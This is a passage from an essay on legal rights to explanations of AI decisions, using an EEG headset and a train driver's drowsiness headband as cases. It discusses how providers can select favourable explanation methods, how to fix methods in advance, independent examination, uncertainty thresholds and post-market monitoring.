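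Article 86's requirements depend on which of two readings the courts adopt. Schnurr favours the narrower one, under which the article covers the system's role in a decision but not the system's output. The GDPR ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* more clearly supports explaining the individual result. Loredan, in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, accordingly assigns global explanations to the period before an automated decision and local ones to the period after.

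A railway that suspends a driver based on a decoder's prediction could give a local explanation by rerunning the decoder with the slow rhythm in the recording weakened and reporting the result. An expert with the recording and the decoder could check that result. Courts haven't yet said whether such an explanation would be enough for a decision based on brain signals.

Probes and interventions are most useful when someone suspects a specific problem, such as age bias in the headband. A regulator could then request a test for that problem. A routine file with probe results for 60 properties would be long and probably of no use to anyone.

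Complying with the Council of Europe's draft would require several documents. Schopp and colleagues suggest traceable documentation for a regulator, a confidence interval for a clinician and a short rationale for a patient. All three should be based on the same stored recording, so that an auditor can check that the patient's version is true.

### When the provider chooses the explanation

Everything in the headset file came from the maker. If the woman had been injured, the maker might prefer an explanation that pointed to her jaw rather than to a faulty electrode. Bordt and colleagues base their objection on this conflict of interest. They call a context adversarial if the people giving and receiving an explanation have opposed interests, as when a bank refuses a loan and the customer wants to challenge the refusal. In a cooperative context, such as debugging, both sides want the most informative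 explanation. Many explanation methods come from cooperative contexts, but legal rights to an explanation matter most in adversarial ones.

A provider can influence an explanation through its choice of method, the method's settings, the reference data and the model itself. Bordt and colleagues demonstrate this with ordinary tables of personal and medical data:

- Four methods explained one model's prediction of the same person's income. SHAP gave the first of 12 inputs a large contribution, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth input highest.
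- In a credit-risk task, a common type of model allowed more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.
- Two models of diabetes agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when the predictions matched.
- In a constructed example, a change of reference data moved almost the entire attribution from one input to another.

The last result would matter a great deal in a dispute over the headset. Suppose the raw score for "lower" is simply jaw tension plus electrode noise, and the maker can choose between two baselines:

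| Recording | Jaw tension | Electrode noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong command | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Baseline A: her quiet nights, with the same loose electrode | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Baseline B: volunteers chewing, with good electrodes | 4 | 0 | 4 |

With baseline A, jaw tension contributes 3 and the electrode 0; with baseline B, the values are reversed. Both explanations add up exactly, and the maker could defend either baseline. The file above used baseline A, her own recordings at rest. If the electrode had been loose on those nights too, the map would not have shown the fault, so an auditor should read the map together with the record of contact quality.

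A maker who can choose among five explanation methods, four baselines, three outputs to explain and two ways of averaging can produce 120 maps. If each map had a 5% chance of supporting the maker's preferred story, and the maps were independent, there would be a 99.8% chance that at least one supported it. Maps from related methods aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but someone who sees only one map can't tell how many the maker tried. Providers can also deliberately make explanations misleading.

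Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that a complicated model generally has no unique "true internal reason" for a decision. This seems right about how much each input contributed, because any way of dividing the credit involves a convention. The argument is less convincing for rerunning the decoder with part of its input replaced. Once someone specifies what to replace and with what, whether the command changes has a definite answer.

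The maker can still select which reruns to present. It might be true that the bed would have gone up if her jaw had been relaxed, if the electrode had been tight, or if the headset had still had last month's weights. The maker would naturally mention the first. The woman or her expert should therefore be able to choose some of the reruns.

### Taking the choice away

One remedy is to choose the explanation method before any dispute arises. The technical documentation could name the method, software version, settings, baseline and output to explain, and the maker would then use them for every disputed recording. Accounting rules similarly stop a company from switching between reasonable ways to value a building whenever the result is inconvenient. The maker could still choose, in advance, a method that rarely shows its own hardware to be at fault, so the assessor should also see results for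 the methods the maker rejected.

The maker should also publish how often the method is wrong. In the headset file, the map found the planted burst in 82% of cases, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. That figure may not hold for natural errors or after the headset's next recalibration, but it gives an auditor an initial estimate.

A check on each map could improve the odds. Suppose a rerun confirms 95% of correct maps and mistakenly confirms 20% of wrong ones. If 82% of maps are correct to begin with, the share of correct maps among those that pass is

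0.82 × 0.95 / (0.82 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.20) ≈ 0.96

About 18% of maps would fail the check, and the maker would tell the users whose maps failed that it had no reliable explanation. But this works only if the check can distinguish correct maps from wrong ones. If both kinds passed equally often, the share of correct maps among those that passed would stay at 82%. In experiments with planted signals, deletion scores did not reliably show which individual maps were correct, so the maker would have to measure how often correct and wrong maps each pass.

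Another remedy is to have an independent party run the explanation method. Bordt and colleagues reply that an examiner who can query the system no longer needs the explanations and should test its behaviour directly. This is persuasive for a question such as whether a lender discriminates, because an examiner can feed in suitable cases and compare the decisions without the lender's account of them.

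When a single EEG trial is disputed, the examiner may not know what to test. Dividing a two-second trial into quarter-second patches at each of 22 electrodes gives 176 patches and 15,400 pairs. Testing them all would be quick with a small network but might take much longer with a large foundation model, and the cause could involve more than two patches. A saliency map can narrow the search, and its accuracy matters little as long as the examiner tests what it suggests and keeps looking if the test fails.

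Bordt and colleagues warn that independent examination would also require considerable staff and resources, even if the examiner had the source code and training data. Authorities may be able to provide the staff and resources to examine a widely used seizure detector, but probably not a decoder for one woman's bed.

### Accuracy, uncertainty and refusing to act

An engineer might object that the whole file comes too late, because explanations mostly describe harm after it has happened. The headset gave its wrong command a score of only 0.71, and a more cautious device would have done nothing. On this view, makers should focus on preventing harm through validated performance, accurate estimates of uncertainty and refusal to act when unsure.

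Schnurr gives this view some support, suggesting that stating how uncertain an output is may sometimes reduce risk more effectively than explaining it. Clinicians also value this information. In a survey of 16 clinicians for a cancer decision tool, reported by the MHRA, none wanted the tool to leave out its uncertainty.

A maker can work out when a device should refuse. Let p be the probability that a command is right, a the harm from carrying out a wrong command, and b the harm from refusing a right one. Acting has an expected harm of (1 − p)a, and refusing has an expected harm of pb. The device should therefore act only if

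p > a / (a + b)

If lowering the bed by mistake is four times as bad as having to repeat a command, the threshold for lowering it is 0.8, and the bed would not have moved at 02:40. Missing a "call" request could be nine times as bad as a false alarm, which would make the threshold for that command 0.1. Using a single threshold for every command, like the headset's 0.6, is therefore poor design.

Suppose the maker raised the threshold to 0.8 for all commands except "call", and this stopped 150 of every 1,000 commands, 43 of them wrong. Errors would fall from 60 to 17, and the woman would have to repeat 107 correct commands, which many users would accept at night. The remaining 17 errors would all have high scores, so a cautious threshold alone can't remove them. The calculation also depends on scores that match real probabilities, and deep networks can give wrong predictions high scores, especially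 when a person's signals drift.

Makers therefore have to keep measuring performance after the sale. In one of the Airlock projects, the MHRA and the company Newton's Tree tested a dashboard that tracks the quality of the data entering an AI system, changes in its output and how often staff agree with it. They reviewed 180 reports at two hospital sites and found a pattern of over-reliance at one. They had no established way to decide how large a change should trigger action. The headset's maker could track electrode contact, the mix of commands and the number that users reverse. Her error rate had doubled before the night of the accident, and a simple alert might have led someone to recalibrate the headset in time.

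It is harder to say how accurate a decoder has to be. Schnurr proposes comparing an AI system with the average person doing the same task, or with an established technical system if one performs better. This could work for sleep staging, which trained staff already do by eye. Nobody can read an imagined hand movement from raw EEG reliably enough to control a bed, so a headset for that task would have to be compared with other devices or held to a standard based on harm.

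Performance evidence also doesn't remove clinicians' demand for explanations. In the same MHRA survey, 12 of the 16 clinicians rated understanding the AI's reasoning as extremely important, and only one was comfortable accepting recommendations without understanding it. The survey was small, and asking about explanations directly probably encouraged favourable answers. The clinicians in the Munich interviews, who raised topics themselves, showed much less interest in explanation tools.

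The case for requiring explanations is strongest when someone has to contest a decision. If a headband's drowsiness flags are right 95% of the time, a train driver suspended over one still can't tell whether it was among the 5% that are wrong. The railway could offer a second measurement, such as a reaction-time test or a neurologist's reading of the EEG. That would let the driver challenge the result without anyone explaining the network, and it may well be fairer than an attribution map. But it would not replace the explanation that the GDPR requires if the suspension was fully automated.
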